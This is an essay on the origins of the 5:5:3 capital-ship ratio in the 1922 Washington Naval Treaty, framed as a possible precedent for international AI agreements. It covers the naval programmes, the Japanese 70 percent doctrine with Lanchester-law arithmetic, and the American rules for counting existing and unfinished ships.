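# The 5:5:3 capital-ship ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and fixed ratios as a model for AI agreements

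## The three navies on the eve of the conference

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep the tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in a 5:5:3 ratio. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the treaty as a precedent. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reviews it alongside seven other agreements that might guide a limit on AI development, while the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats it as a warning against signing such an agreement.

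### What a capital ship was

Capital ships were the two largest kinds of gun-armed warship, battleships and battlecruisers. Battleships had the heaviest guns and the thickest armour afloat. Battlecruisers had guns of much the same size, but their designers gave up armour to gain speed. The treaty's drafters defined a capital ship more precisely, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns over 8 inches in bore. The newest capital ships of 1921 had 16-inch guns.

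The tons measure a ship's weight, which naval architects call its displacement because a floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water. That weight changes with whatever is on board, so the negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship complete and ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and provisions, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an essay on a naval history blog, explains why fuel was left out. American warships had to cross the Pacific and so carried far more fuel than, say, Italian ones built for the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, an American ship of a given tonnage would have had less weight left for guns and armour. No ship ever went to sea in the standard condition, but the definition gave the powers a common unit.

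Governments measured naval power in capital ships because they expected a battle between them to decide a war at sea. In 1914 all eight great powers had strong fleets. An essay from the U.S. Naval Institute describes a belief, common to admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens, that the battleships at the core of a fleet must constantly grow in number and quality, whether to deter a war or to win it. The First World War weakened that belief. The British and German battle fleets fought one large battle, off Jutland in 1916, which was indecisive, and German submarines did far more damage. After the war Billy Mitchell, an American army airman, insisted that aircraft could sink battleships with bombs. Some of the statesmen who bargained over capital ships in 1921 already doubted that the ships were worth having, and this must have made the ships easier to give up.

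The American ships were expensive. In July 1916 the U.S. Senate voted for ten battleships at no more than $11.5 million each and capped the cost of each battlecruiser at $15 million (roll call 194 of the 64th Congress, in the Voteview database). According to U.S. Navy records, no firm offered a fixed price when the Navy Department opened bids for the battlecruisers that December, and the four companies that bid wanted their costs plus a profit.

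Capital ships were also slow to build. Congress approved sixteen in 1916, and by November 1921 the US Navy had finished one of them. Part of the delay came from the war, since after April 1917 the navy needed small antisubmarine escorts more than battleships. But the problem was general. Naval Gazing remarks that no proper battleship begun after its country entered a war was ready in time to fight in it. A government therefore had to order its fleet years ahead, guessing what its rivals would have by then, and its rivals could see the order and respond.

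### Three building programmes

The American programme dates from the summer of 1915, when President Woodrow Wilson, who had until then favoured modest yearly additions to the fleet, asked the navy for a long-term plan. Svonavec's *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives* traces the plan through Congress. The navy proposed sixteen capital ships and 180 other vessels over five years, for $500 million. No previous administration had asked for several years of ships at once, and Lemuel Padgett, the Democrat who chaired the House naval committee, called the idea an "ethereal dream". The House cut the plan to one year and five battlecruisers. The Senate restored the full programme and shortened the schedule from five years to three. The whole programme became law in August 1916, including ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Wilson promised a "Navy Second to None", which meant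 a navy equal to Britain's.

The House version included an amendment by Walter Hensley, an opponent of naval spending, that called on the president to arrange a disarmament conference after the war. William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, supported the ships because he feared that a weak navy would invite war, but within five years he was leading the campaign to stop their construction.

Japan planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers, but the standard for "modern" kept changing. According to Old Tokyo, a history website, the battleship Nagato, with 16-inch guns, so outclassed ships only five years older that Japanese planners restarted the count with her and began to write off the older ones. In 1920 a reluctant Diet, the Japanese parliament, agreed to pay for the rest of the sixteen by 1927. *Japanese Navy* (1920), a telegram from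 Tokyo printed in the Marlborough Express, reports the navy minister's evidence to a Diet committee that July. He put the new estimates at 680 million yen, which covered four battleships, four battlecruisers, twelve cruisers and smaller craft. He also said Japan could build two capital ships a year. At that rate a fleet of sixteen would take eight years, by which time the first ships would be going out of date.

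Britain had the largest fleet of the three and the least on order. It traditionally kept to a "two-power standard", a navy bigger than the next two combined. But except for the battlecruiser Hood, its capital ships came from designs older than Jutland. The Admiralty responded with a class of four battlecruisers, larger than any warship afloat and armed with 16-inch guns. By November 1921 the government had only recently placed the orders, and the yards had barely begun work. Accounts differ on whether to count these ships. The United States listed four British ships as under construction that month, while Naval Gazing says that Britain had no battleships building.

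The American delegation brought a count of all three fleets to the conference. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on arms control, lists the ships it proposed to scrap, and The Spectator (1921) reported how many it proposed to keep. Adding the two together gives the position in November 1921:

| Capital ships | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 33 | 41 | 20 |
| Under construction | 15 | 4 | 7 |
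| Planned, not begun | none | none | 8 |

The first row overstates Britain's strength, because many of the completed ships were close to worthless against the new ones. On the American count, each navy had finished only one capital ship of post-Jutland design: America's Maryland, Britain's Hood and Japan's Nagato. Nearly all the other new ships were still being built or planned, and Britain was far behind in these. A press cable of March 1921, in the newspaper archive of the National Library of New Zealand, predicted that by 1928 the United States would have eighteen capital ships and Japan sixteen, with Britain in third place. This forecast was alarming for a country that had thought of itself as first at sea for a century.

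### Why each government wanted to stop

The United States could afford the naval race better than anyone, but Congress was unwilling to pay for it. Wilson had told Americans that they could either join the League of Nations, the new organisation for collective security, or arm themselves for a world without it. The Senate refused the League, and Wilson went on building. Senator Borah wanted to show that this was a false choice. He tried to cut the money for battleships and introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to agree on large reductions in naval building. Congress adopted the resolution overwhelmingly.

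This put the new president, Warren Harding, in an awkward position. Before taking office he had called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", and he meant to complete Wilson's ships. According to *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, the conference appealed to him partly because he stood to gain whether it succeeded or failed. If the other powers accepted a bold American offer, he would have satisfied the public. If they refused, they would take the blame and he could ask Congress again for the money. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, dined with Harding during the preparations and did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept. A month before the opening, Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the others at first and, if that failed, race them. His wish to stop building was therefore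 more conditional than that of Congress.

The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, vowed to resign rather than preside over the loss of first place. But Britain owed the United States large war debts, and Lloyd George feared that Washington would demand harsher repayment terms if the two countries entered a naval race. In December 1920 he told his colleagues that a decision to compete would be their biggest since 1914. The economy then shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, a fall that Britain did not see again until 2020. Newspapers that normally called for more warships now called for fewer, and Lord Rothermere's Sunday Pictorial attacked "the folly of the big battleship". Lloyd George agreed that the day of the capital ship was over, and even offered Rothermere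 the ministry in charge of the navy. Rothermere declined, and the post went to Lord Lee, who had orders to cut spending and, if necessary, to tell the admirals to go to hell.

Lloyd George's government knew it could no longer outbuild everyone. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* uses a telegram from Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, to show that when the conference met, he was still worried its failure would drag Britain into a general arms race.

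Japan was by far the poorest of the three. Naval Gazing puts its economy at 18 percent of the American one. Its naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to about 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. The Auckland Star reported in *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921) that in March 1921 the Diet voted half the national revenue to armaments and attached a resolution warning that public discipline was deteriorating as it became harder to make a living. Japan's economy contracted by more than 8 percent that year, and the government was looking to Wall Street for loans.

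Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and later Japan's chief delegate at Washington, felt this most sharply. He had himself won the government's approval for the eight-eight fleet, but he now complained that national wealth had not grown in step with naval spending, and said, "I am at my wit's end." His navy held that it needed at least 70 percent of American strength, but every month of unrestricted building made that harder to reach, because the Americans could add ships faster. An agreement that stopped the American programme would save Japan money and might also leave it safer. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, wanted to spend the savings on infrastructure and schools. He became prime minister in November 1921, after an ultranationalist murdered his predecessor, Hara Takashi.

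### The Anglo-Japanese alliance

Besides money, the future of the Anglo-Japanese alliance was at issue. The two countries had been allies since 1902 and had last renewed their treaty in 1911, for a ten-year term due to end on 13 July 1921. *Far Eastern questions* (Capistrano, 2022) uses the Foreign Office papers to trace the British argument about what to do next.

Germany and Russia, the powers the alliance had guarded against, no longer counted in East Asia, and Japan's chief remaining rival was the United States. The alliance did not oblige Britain to fight the Americans, and in 1920 British officials assured the American ambassador that any new version would make this "quite clear". Washington still worried, because the two navies that the American navy measured itself against belonged to countries pledged to each other. The United States also wanted an "open door" in China, meaning equal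 access for every country's trade and no further carving up of Chinese territory, while Japan wanted special rights in Manchuria and elsewhere. The British ambassador in Washington, Auckland Geddes, repeatedly warned Curzon that Americans would take any renewal as support for Japanese policy in China.

H. G. Parlett of the British embassy in Tokyo argued that without a definite promise of American help, Britain could not safely drop the alliance, because doing so would leave Japan isolated and "thus potentially an enemy". In January 1921 a Foreign Office committee unanimously concluded that Britain should drop the alliance and try to replace it with a three-way understanding with Japan and the United States. By late May the Cabinet was inclined to renew the alliance unless such an understanding could be reached. Canada and Australia disagreed about renewal. On 30 June the Lord Chancellor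 ruled that the alliance would not lapse automatically in July. It was still in force when the delegates reached Washington, where they replaced it.

While the alliance lasted, an American government that saw the British and Japanese fleets as a possible combination was unlikely to agree to limit its own, and Britain would not break with Japan without getting something in return. Capistrano concludes that no naval agreement could have lasted without a wider settlement, and that the British understood this before the Americans did. Because of archive closures, he worked mainly from British records, which may lead him to give the British too much credit, but American records support his account of the agenda.

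### The invitations

On 28 June 1921 the American ambassador in London, George Harvey, suggested to Curzon that Britain, the United States and Japan discuss naval strength in the Pacific. Curzon asked whether the talks could cover the region's whole political future, and a week later he formally proposed that the United States call a conference. On 8 July the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, sounded out Britain, Japan, France and Italy about a meeting on limiting armament. The U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* for that year records that he then accepted the British proposal to add Pacific and Far Eastern questions, but refused a British suggestion for a preliminary conference. Japan held back from the Far Eastern half of the agenda. In a telegram that the State Department later published, Hughes remarked that this aloofness would almost surely turn opinion against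 Japan.

The formal invitations went out on 11 August 1921. The White House (1921) gave the cost of armaments as the first reason for the meeting, calling it the greater part of the burden on enterprise and prosperity. It set the date for 11 November, the third anniversary of the armistice. Harding spent that day at Arlington National Cemetery, dedicating the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier, and the conference opened the next morning, 12 November.

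## Why the Japanese navy asked for 70 percent

The Japanese navy's claim to 70 percent of American strength was at least fourteen years old when the delegates met in Washington. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Sadao Asada traces the claim to 1907, when the government adopted its first Imperial National Defence Policy. By then the navy was relying on the eight-eight programme to supply the ships. The navy also named the United States as its "hypothetical enemy", the power against which it measured itself.

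### The staff college and its war plan

The 70 percent figure came from research by two instructors at the Naval Staff College, Satō Tetsutarō and Akiyama Saneyuki. Bose (2020), in *Influence of Alfred Thayer Mahan on Japanese Maritime Strategy*, describes how Mahan, an American naval officer, influenced both men. Mahan's books taught that a country wins control of the sea by destroying the enemy's main fleet, if possible in one great battle. Akiyama went to the United States in 1897. The Naval War College would not admit him, so he visited Mahan in New York and got a reading list from him. The next year he sailed with the American squadron that blockaded the Spanish fleet in Cuba. Back in Tokyo, he taught officers to test their plans in table-top war games, as the Americans did.

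Satō and Akiyama started from a common belief of the time that a fleet attacking another in its home waters needed 50 percent more firepower than the defender. An attacker would have exactly that advantage over a defender with two-thirds of its strength, so 70 percent put Japan slightly above the threshold. At 70 percent, Akiyama rated Japan's chances of victory as even, and Satō rated them as slightly better than even.

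Akiyama also worked out how to fight the battle. The Japanese fleet would draw the Americans across the Pacific and destroy them close to Japan, in what he called "interceptive operations". The model was Tsushima, the strait where in 1905 Japan had crushed a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway round the world. Akiyama drafted the orders for that battle, and a 1977 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes his seven-stage plan. Torpedo craft would attack the Russians on their approach, the battle fleet would engage them by day, the torpedo craft would return at night, and the Japanese would finally drive the survivors towards a minefield off Vladivostok. The Russians entered the strait unseen and the opening torpedo attacks never took place, but the main fleet still won. Tsushima was therefore good evidence that a tired fleet fights badly, but it did not show that small craft could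 wear down an approaching fleet.

The war plan of 1918 applied the same idea to the Pacific. Japan would first capture the American base on Luzon, in the Philippines, then intercept and annihilate the approaching American fleet. Bose dates the formal strategy of "gradual attrition" to the years after the treaty, when the navy needed to make up for a lower ratio, though Akiyama was teaching successive attacks on an approaching enemy by 1904. According to Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, Japanese officers gamed the ambush many times between the wars but never found the American fleet and predicted its route quickly enough to concentrate their submarines and light forces against it.

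### The arithmetic

The whole American fleet has a superiority of 143 to 100 over a Japanese fleet of 70 percent, and 167 to 100 over one of 60 percent. The supposed requirement of 150 to 100 falls between the two, so Japanese officers thought the ten-point difference, which looked trivial to civilians, would decide whether they won or lost.

A simple model of battle gives an idea of what the ten points were worth. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published his square law in 1914, after the staff college had settled on its figure, so it is a check on the rule and was not its source. Suppose that every ship on each side destroys enemy ships at the same steady rate, k. If A and B are the numbers of ships still afloat, then

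dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

Dividing one equation by the other gives A dA = B dB, which means that A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. A fleet's fighting strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers. If the American fleet is 1, a Japanese fleet of 0.7 has a strength of 0.49, and a fleet of 0.6 has a strength of 0.36. If the two sides fight until the smaller fleet is gone, the larger one has √(A² − B²) left. The American fleet would keep √0.51, or 71 percent of its ships, against a Japanese fleet of 0.7, and √0.64, or 80 percent, against a fleet of 0.6.

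The law assumes that every ship can fire at any enemy ship, that gunners shift at once from a sunken target to a live one, and that ships and crews are equally good on both sides. It also assumes that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. Real battle lines met none of these conditions fully. Equal quality was an especially poor assumption. Zimm reports that in 1922 the American Naval War College calculated that the British line, equal to the American one under the treaty, was three to six times as strong at ranges of 24,000 to 30,000 yards, because British guns reached further.

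Even if its assumptions hold, the model only partly supports the Japanese rule. It has no threshold at a superiority of 50 percent, and it predicts that a fleet of 70 always loses to a fleet of 100. A ratio of 70 percent is sufficient only if something weakens the attacker before the battle starts.

The most obvious possible reason for the 70 percent figure was distance. According to Zimm, the American navy had a rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles from its main base, because of poor maintenance, fouled hulls, falling morale and enemy attacks on the way. Bose says the Japanese who came up with the 70 percent figure used the same rule. Over 3,000 miles the loss is 30 percent, so an American fleet with a strength of 100 would arrive with 70. It would be evenly matched against a Japanese fleet of 70, but would defeat a fleet of 60 and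 keep about half of its remaining strength (36 of 70).

This apparent confirmation depends heavily on how one applies the rule. Bose puts the distance from Hawaii to the Philippines at 3,000 miles, but Manila is more than 4,500 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor. An American fleet of 100 ships that lost 45 percent on the way would arrive with 55, and a Japanese fleet of 60 would be stronger. If instead all 100 American ships arrive but each is 30 percent less effective, their strength under the square law is 0.7 × 100², and Japan needs 84 ships to match it. Plausible readings of the same rule of thumb therefore put the break-even point anywhere from 55 to 84 percent.

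There is also a danger of counting the advantage twice. An attacker that starts with 150 and loses 30 percent arrives with 105, just ahead of a defender's 100, so the 50 percent margin may only be an allowance for the voyage. If the attacker instead needed that margin on arrival, 60 percent was already more than enough for Japan, because the Americans would have reached the battle with 70 against 60, a superiority of only 17 percent.

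### One fleet and two oceans

All these figures compare whole navies, but the United States had two coasts to defend. William Braisted, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, notes that before the First World War the American navy kept its most powerful forces in the Atlantic to face Germany. If it had left even half of its capital ships there, a Japanese fleet 70 percent the size of the American one would have outnumbered the rest by seven to five. The Panama Canal, which opened in 1914, made it much easier to combine the two halves. But the navy continued to divide its fleet in peacetime, and by 1924 it kept twelve battleships in the Pacific and six in the Atlantic.

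With a third of the American fleet in the Atlantic, 67 of every 100 ships remain to face Japan. The table shows the outcome under the square law, counting the full American fleet as 100 ships and treating the loss on the voyage as a loss of ships.

| American ships at the battle | Against a Japanese fleet of 70 | Against a Japanese fleet of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (whole fleet, no loss on the way) | United States wins with 71 left | United States wins with 80 left |
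| 70 (whole fleet, 30 percent lost on the way) | Neither side wins | United States wins with 36 left |
| 67 (a third in the Atlantic, no loss on the way) | Japan wins with 21 left | United States wins with 29 left |
| 47 (a third in the Atlantic, 30 percent lost on the way) | Japan wins with 52 left | Japan wins with 38 left |

In the last case, Japan wins at either ratio. Where the Americans kept their ships and how long they needed to assemble them could matter more than the ten percentage points in dispute.

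In their 1924 plan, American planners called for a force 50 percent stronger than the Japanese navy to assemble at Hawaii within ten days of the start of operations, after forty days' warning. If Japan had 60 percent of American strength, this force would require 90 percent of the American fleet. If Japan had 70 percent, the force would require 105 percent, more ships than the United States owned.

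### The same estimate in Washington

The Americans had arrived at their threshold before the conference. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the Chief of Naval Operations, declared that the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan to make up for its inadequate bases in the Pacific. He also thought that an American fleet outnumbered three to two by the British could still stop them from using their bases in the western Atlantic. He thus claimed much the same defensive advantage for the United States at 67 percent of British strength as the Japanese claimed at 70 percent of American strength.

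Before the conference, the State Department asked the General Board, the senior officers who advised the U.S. navy secretary, for a plan. The board replied that the United States needed a fleet twice the size of Japan's, which would have put Japan at 50 percent.

Japanese officers knew about the American requirement. Asada reports that in October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a secret American plan for an offensive across the Pacific, and that the naval staff concluded from such reports that the Americans needed at least a three-to-two advantage. Katō Kanji, a former president of the staff college who went to Washington as naval adviser, was not surprised. He argued that planners who began from the same premises and reliable data were bound to reach the same conclusions, and that this was why the Americans tried to impose 60 percent and the Japanese insisted on 70.

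His explanation is persuasive. Both navies put the threshold at two-thirds, so they could not agree on a ratio, because any figure above that denied the Americans the margin they thought they needed to attack and any figure below it gave them that margin. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), an entry in the encyclopedia *1914-1918-online*, goes further and says that the American delegation asked for 60 percent because of this estimate. That is probably too strong, since the delegation justified its figure by a count of existing ships, but the estimate does help explain why the Americans would not go up to 70 percent.

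American officers did not think that holding Japan to 60 percent made them safe either. Zimm writes that they saw the resulting advantage of seven to six in the western Pacific as barely adequate. Their war games generally showed that a direct advance to the Philippines could end in disaster. By 1934 the U.S. Navy had adopted a plan to advance more slowly, from one island base to the next.

### Analysis or budget argument

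There is some evidence that the rule was a device for getting ships. Satō owed his career as a theorist to Yamamoto Gombei, a navy minister who was fighting the army for money. In 1899 Yamamoto sent him to study naval strategy and history in Britain and the United States so that he could make the case for sea power at home. Satō's book appeared in 1901, and army supporters in the Diet were so angry that they cut the navy's building plans.

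Choosing the United States as the enemy was also convenient for the navy. Satō borrowed from Mahan the principle that a navy should prepare for the most formidable danger, even if another was more probable. In 1907 that meant the United States, though Japan had no immediate prospect of war with it. Asada calls America then little more than a "budgetary enemy", a pretext for larger appropriations. As late as July 1917 Katō Tomosaburō told the cabinet that the United States was the first hypothetical enemy "from the viewpoint of naval armaments". Stating the requirement as a percentage of the American fleet also helped the navy, because the requirement rose whenever Congress voted for more ships.

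The evidence for the 50 percent premise was weak too. In October 1937 the U.S. Naval Institute published a count of 99 battles, of which the attacker had won 80. Of the 60 victorious attackers whose relative strength was known, 33 had the weaker fleet. This suggests that no fixed margin of numbers decided battles at sea. It does not refute the premise, because "attack" in this count seems to mean taking the initiative in the battle, not crossing an ocean to reach it, and Akiyama also instructed Japanese commanders to take the initiative in battle.

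Still, a budget argument alone does not explain why American officers, who had no interest in enlarging the Japanese navy, independently arrived at nearly the same threshold. It also does not explain why the Japanese asked for so little. A navy that only wanted money could have demanded equality, but Japanese officers described 70 percent as "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense". Most likely, the rule began as an honest staff estimate of the real advantage of fighting near home, and the navy then used it to get money and came to believe it was far more precise than the evidence allowed.

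That belief hardened as relations with the United States worsened. Japan expanded in China and Siberia during the war, the United States tried to contain that expansion, and agitation against Japanese immigrants revived in California. By 1918 many officers on the naval staff thought Japan would probably have to fight the United States. In late July 1921, with the conference approaching, a special navy committee resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70 percent of American strength. It sent the resolution to Katō Tomosaburō, who ignored it because he wanted a free hand at Washington.

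## The American proposal and the counting of existing strength

The conference met in Memorial Continental Hall. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes a packed house of prime ministers, admirals, congressmen and some four hundred journalists. Harding gave a welcome speech and left. Hughes spoke next and presented a finished plan for limiting the three largest navies, including the names of the ships each country would scrap. The journalist William Allen White called it "the most intensely dramatic moment I have ever witnessed".

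### The plan

Hughes began by recalling that the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had both taken up the limitation of armaments but had produced only resolutions asking governments to study it. In his argument, which the Senate printed with the plan in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he reasoned that every new ship gives a rival a reason to build another, so an agreement that only regulated the race would not last, and the powers had to end it. He argued that this meant giving up ships on which they had already spent enormous sums. No country would do so alone, so they had to act together, and each had to find its share of the sacrifice fair.

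He applied four principles. The three powers would abandon all current and planned capital-ship building. They would also scrap some of their older ships. The plan would "in general" take into account the existing strength of each navy. Capital-ship tonnage would be the measure of a navy's strength, and each country could have smaller warships in proportion to it.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
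|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to scrap | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total to scrap | 30 (845,740 tons) | 23 (583,375 tons) | 17 (448,928 tons) |
| Ships to keep | 18 (about 501,000 tons) | 22 (about 604,000 tons) | 10 (about 300,000 tons) |
| Later ceiling | 500,000 tons | 500,000 tons | 300,000 tons |

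The new ships were at very different stages. The United States had spent more than $330 million on its fifteen, and some were over 80 percent complete. Britain had spent money on its four but had not laid them down. Japan's seven included the battleship Mutsu, which Hughes classed as launched but unfinished, and two battlecruisers for which the yards had only gathered material. Japan would also give up eight ships it had planned but not begun, and these have no tonnage in the table.

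The Tampa Times carried the Associated Press total for all three countries, 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage matches the table, but the table lists 70 ships. The press evidently left the four British battlecruisers out of the ship count but included their tonnage. Some of the nineteen older British ships had already been sent for scrapping, so Britain's contribution was smaller than its 583,375 tons suggest. The United States was offering well over half of the new tonnage.

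Britain would have kept the largest fleet at first. Equality with the United States would come only as the two countries replaced their ships, and Hughes wanted a "naval holiday" of at least ten years before anyone laid down a replacement. After that a country could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion, with a new one of no more than 35,000 tons, as long as it stayed under its ceiling. (The treaty raised the ceilings to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.)

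Several clauses were meant to prevent evasion. Each government would tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and finished the ship. No yard could make parts of a hull, engine or gun before the authorisation, which would have stopped a country from stockpiling the parts of a battleship and assembling them quickly. Countries also could not buy warships abroad or sell their own to another navy.

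Hughes extended the same proportions to smaller craft. His proposal would allow the United States and Britain 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers each. Japan would be allowed 270,000, 54,000 and 48,000 tons, respectively. He left out aircraft because a country could easily adapt commercial ones for naval use and no limit seemed practicable.

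### The advice Hughes set aside

The navy's senior officers had wanted something quite different. In July 1921 Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, asked the General Board to work out an "equitable relativity" among the five main navies. Two weeks later Hughes asked the Board for a "yardstick". According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991), the Board started from the wars the United States might have to fight. The Board thought it "reasonably certain" that Japan would join Britain in any war against America. So besides a two-to-one margin over Japan, it wanted a navy equal to Britain's or, if the Anglo-Japanese alliance survived, to the British and Japanese navies combined.

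The Board proposed very large tonnages of 1,000,000 each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan. This put Japan at 60 percent of American strength, although the Board had asked for a margin of two to one. The Board probably chose these figures because it meant the powers to complete most of the ships they had already begun. The ten ships that Hughes later let Japan keep, together with the seven he wanted scrapped, come to about 589,000 tons. By the same count, the United States would have had about 1,119,000 tons and Britain only 776,000. Britain could then have built five more battlecruisers of the size it had just ordered before reaching the limit.

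Roosevelt objected to this. Douglas reports in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that Roosevelt later wrote that the Board had estimated "naval needs" and that the result was "not a limitation of armaments for the United States but an increase". He turned to William Pratt, a captain on the Board whom he considered "the ablest naval statesman", and together they developed the idea of using existing strength. Hughes and the American delegation adopted the two men's "stop now" plan despite the Board's protests.

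Hughes had good political reasons to overrule the Board. Congress did not want to pay for the ships already under construction, and a treaty requiring the country to finish them would have defeated the purpose of the conference. He also could not have presented the Board's reasoning to Japan. Demanding a fleet twice the size of Japan's because Japan was a probable enemy would have encouraged Japan to make a similar calculation about the United States.

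Although Hughes broke with the General Board, he kept its ratio. His ceilings of 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons were exactly half of the Board's, so the 5:5:3 ratio was already in the American navy's papers before Roosevelt and Pratt made existing strength the basis for the proposal.

### Why stopping was easier to defend than need

Hughes gave his fullest defence of the ratio in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram sent about a week after the speech. Katō Tomosaburō had reportedly announced that Japan's geographical position entitled it to slightly more than 60 percent in general tonnage, and perhaps to near equality in purely defensive vessels. Hughes argued that the only alternatives were competition or "stopping where we are". He thought that raising the ratio on "general assumptions of national needs" would bring back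 competitive building.

He was largely right about this. Both navies worked from the same three-to-two threshold, so no ratio could meet the needs of both. Britain could also have cited the needs of an empire with worldwide sea routes. Nobody at the conference had the authority to decide between these claims, and conceding one would have strengthened the others.

The three navies could probably agree more easily on existing ships than on what each country needed, because capital ships were too large to hide and their size and construction progress were matters of fact. When naval officers from the three countries met in November to check the American calculations, they found "no important difference so far as figures were concerned", Hughes told the French ambassador, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand*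 (1921).

The order of business also helped. Some people had wanted the conference to settle the disputes over China and the Pacific before it discussed navies, but Hughes refused to delay either subject until the other was settled. The Spectator approved. Writing in the first week, it guessed that diplomats who began with the political facts and then tried to fit their armaments to them would probably have achieved "nothing at all". The record of the two Hague conferences gives that guess some support.

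Existing strength was not quite as neutral a principle as Hughes presented it, however. He did not apply it to France and Italy, whose tonnage he reserved for later because of "extraordinary conditions" created by the war. In the conversation with the French ambassador, he explained that the United States, Britain and Japan were different because they were in a position to go on building. The exception was sensible, but in making it Hughes conceded that a count of ships could treat a country unfairly and that special circumstances, which Japan was also claiming, might justify departing from the count.

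The telegram to Tokyo has a similar weakness. Hughes wrote that "we have not selected a ratio for Japan" and had only taken existing strength. A few lines later he added that the count came out nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and that he had offered 10 to 6 "to be very liberal". If so, the Americans did select a ratio, because they chose a round figure above the range their count produced.

### How to count an unfinished ship

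The American rule gave partial credit for ships under construction. A ship that was 50 percent complete counted as half a ship of its size, according to a press cable of 19 November in the newspaper archive of the National Library of New Zealand. A country's existing strength was therefore the tonnage of its finished ships plus, for each unfinished ship, its planned tonnage multiplied by the fraction already built.

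The totals in Hughes's plan are enough for a rough illustration of what this rule did. Take only the ships that each country would keep, and suppose that every unfinished American and Japanese ship receives the same fraction of credit, c. In thousands of tons, Japan's share of American strength is then

(300 + 289c) / (501 + 618c).

The ratio is 60 percent with no credit (c = 0), 55 percent with half credit, and 53 percent with full credit. Japan's unfinished tonnage was only 47 percent of America's, so the more credit unfinished ships receive, the closer the ratio moves to 47 percent. The real ships were at many different stages of construction and the experts worked ship by ship, so these figures show the direction and rough size of the effect, not the conference's own results.

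The count also depends on which older ships are included. The next table adds those Hughes wanted to scrap. It leaves out Britain's four battlecruisers because work on them had barely begun.

| Ships counted (thousands of tons) | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships to keep | 501 | 604 | 300 | 60% |
| Ships to keep, plus half credit for unfinished ones | 810 | 604 | 444 | 55% |
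| All completed ships | 728 | 1,016 | 460 | 63% |
| All completed ships, plus half credit for unfinished ones | 1,037 | 1,016 | 604 | 58% |

Hughes's statement that Japan was nearer 50 than 60 percent is hard to reproduce from these totals. It is true only if one leaves out most of the older ships and gives generous credit for the new ones, and then only barely. His offer of 60 percent was probably less liberal than he made it sound.

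Japanese experts objected to giving any credit for unfinished ships. An unfinished battleship cannot fight and is not part of "existing strength" in the ordinary sense of the words. Leaving these ships out raises Japan's share to between 60 and 63 percent. The result also depended on which ships counted as finished. Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported on 19 November that Japanese newspapers considered the Mutsu already in commission. Counting her 33,800 tons as finished, with no credit for any other unfinished ship, raises Japan to 67 percent of the American ships to be kept, or 68 percent of all completed ships.

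That is close to the 70 percent that the Japanese navy wanted. By 30 November the Australian Press Association had reported, with caution, a rumour that Katō Tomosaburō had given Hughes and the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour, findings by naval experts that supported 10:10:7. If so, the experts' count produced the same figure that a navy committee in Tokyo had declared indispensable in July, before anyone had proposed counting existing strength. This invites the suspicion that the Japanese had a ratio in mind and preferred the counting method that led to it, and the Americans may have done the same.

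The Americans nevertheless had a serious argument for the credit. They had paid for the work, and if the talks failed they could finish the ships. A count that ignored them would have treated a navy with fifteen capital ships under construction as no stronger than one with none. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) supports this view, drawing from the conference the general lesson that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters greatly, as well as the forces it already has. But the rule gave the United States full credit for what it had built, even though Congress might never have paid to finish the ships.

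The credit also mattered because existing strength could support American equality with Britain only if unfinished ships counted. Without it, Britain was ahead of the United States by about 20 percent in the ships to be kept and 40 percent in all completed ships, though the second figure is somewhat too high because Britain had already scrapped some of its oldest ships. With half credit, the two full fleets were almost equal. Hughes called the point "very important" to the United States "for obvious reasons", and equality with Britain was probably one of them. He could hardly have dropped the credit to satisfy Japan and kept it when he dealt with Britain.

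### The choice of date

The date of the count mattered as much as the counting rule. In the summer of 1916, the United States would have received no credit for its new programme because it had not begun any of the ships. By November 1921 it had begun them all. Japan's programme ran later, so a count at that time gave Japan no credit for the eight ships it had only planned.

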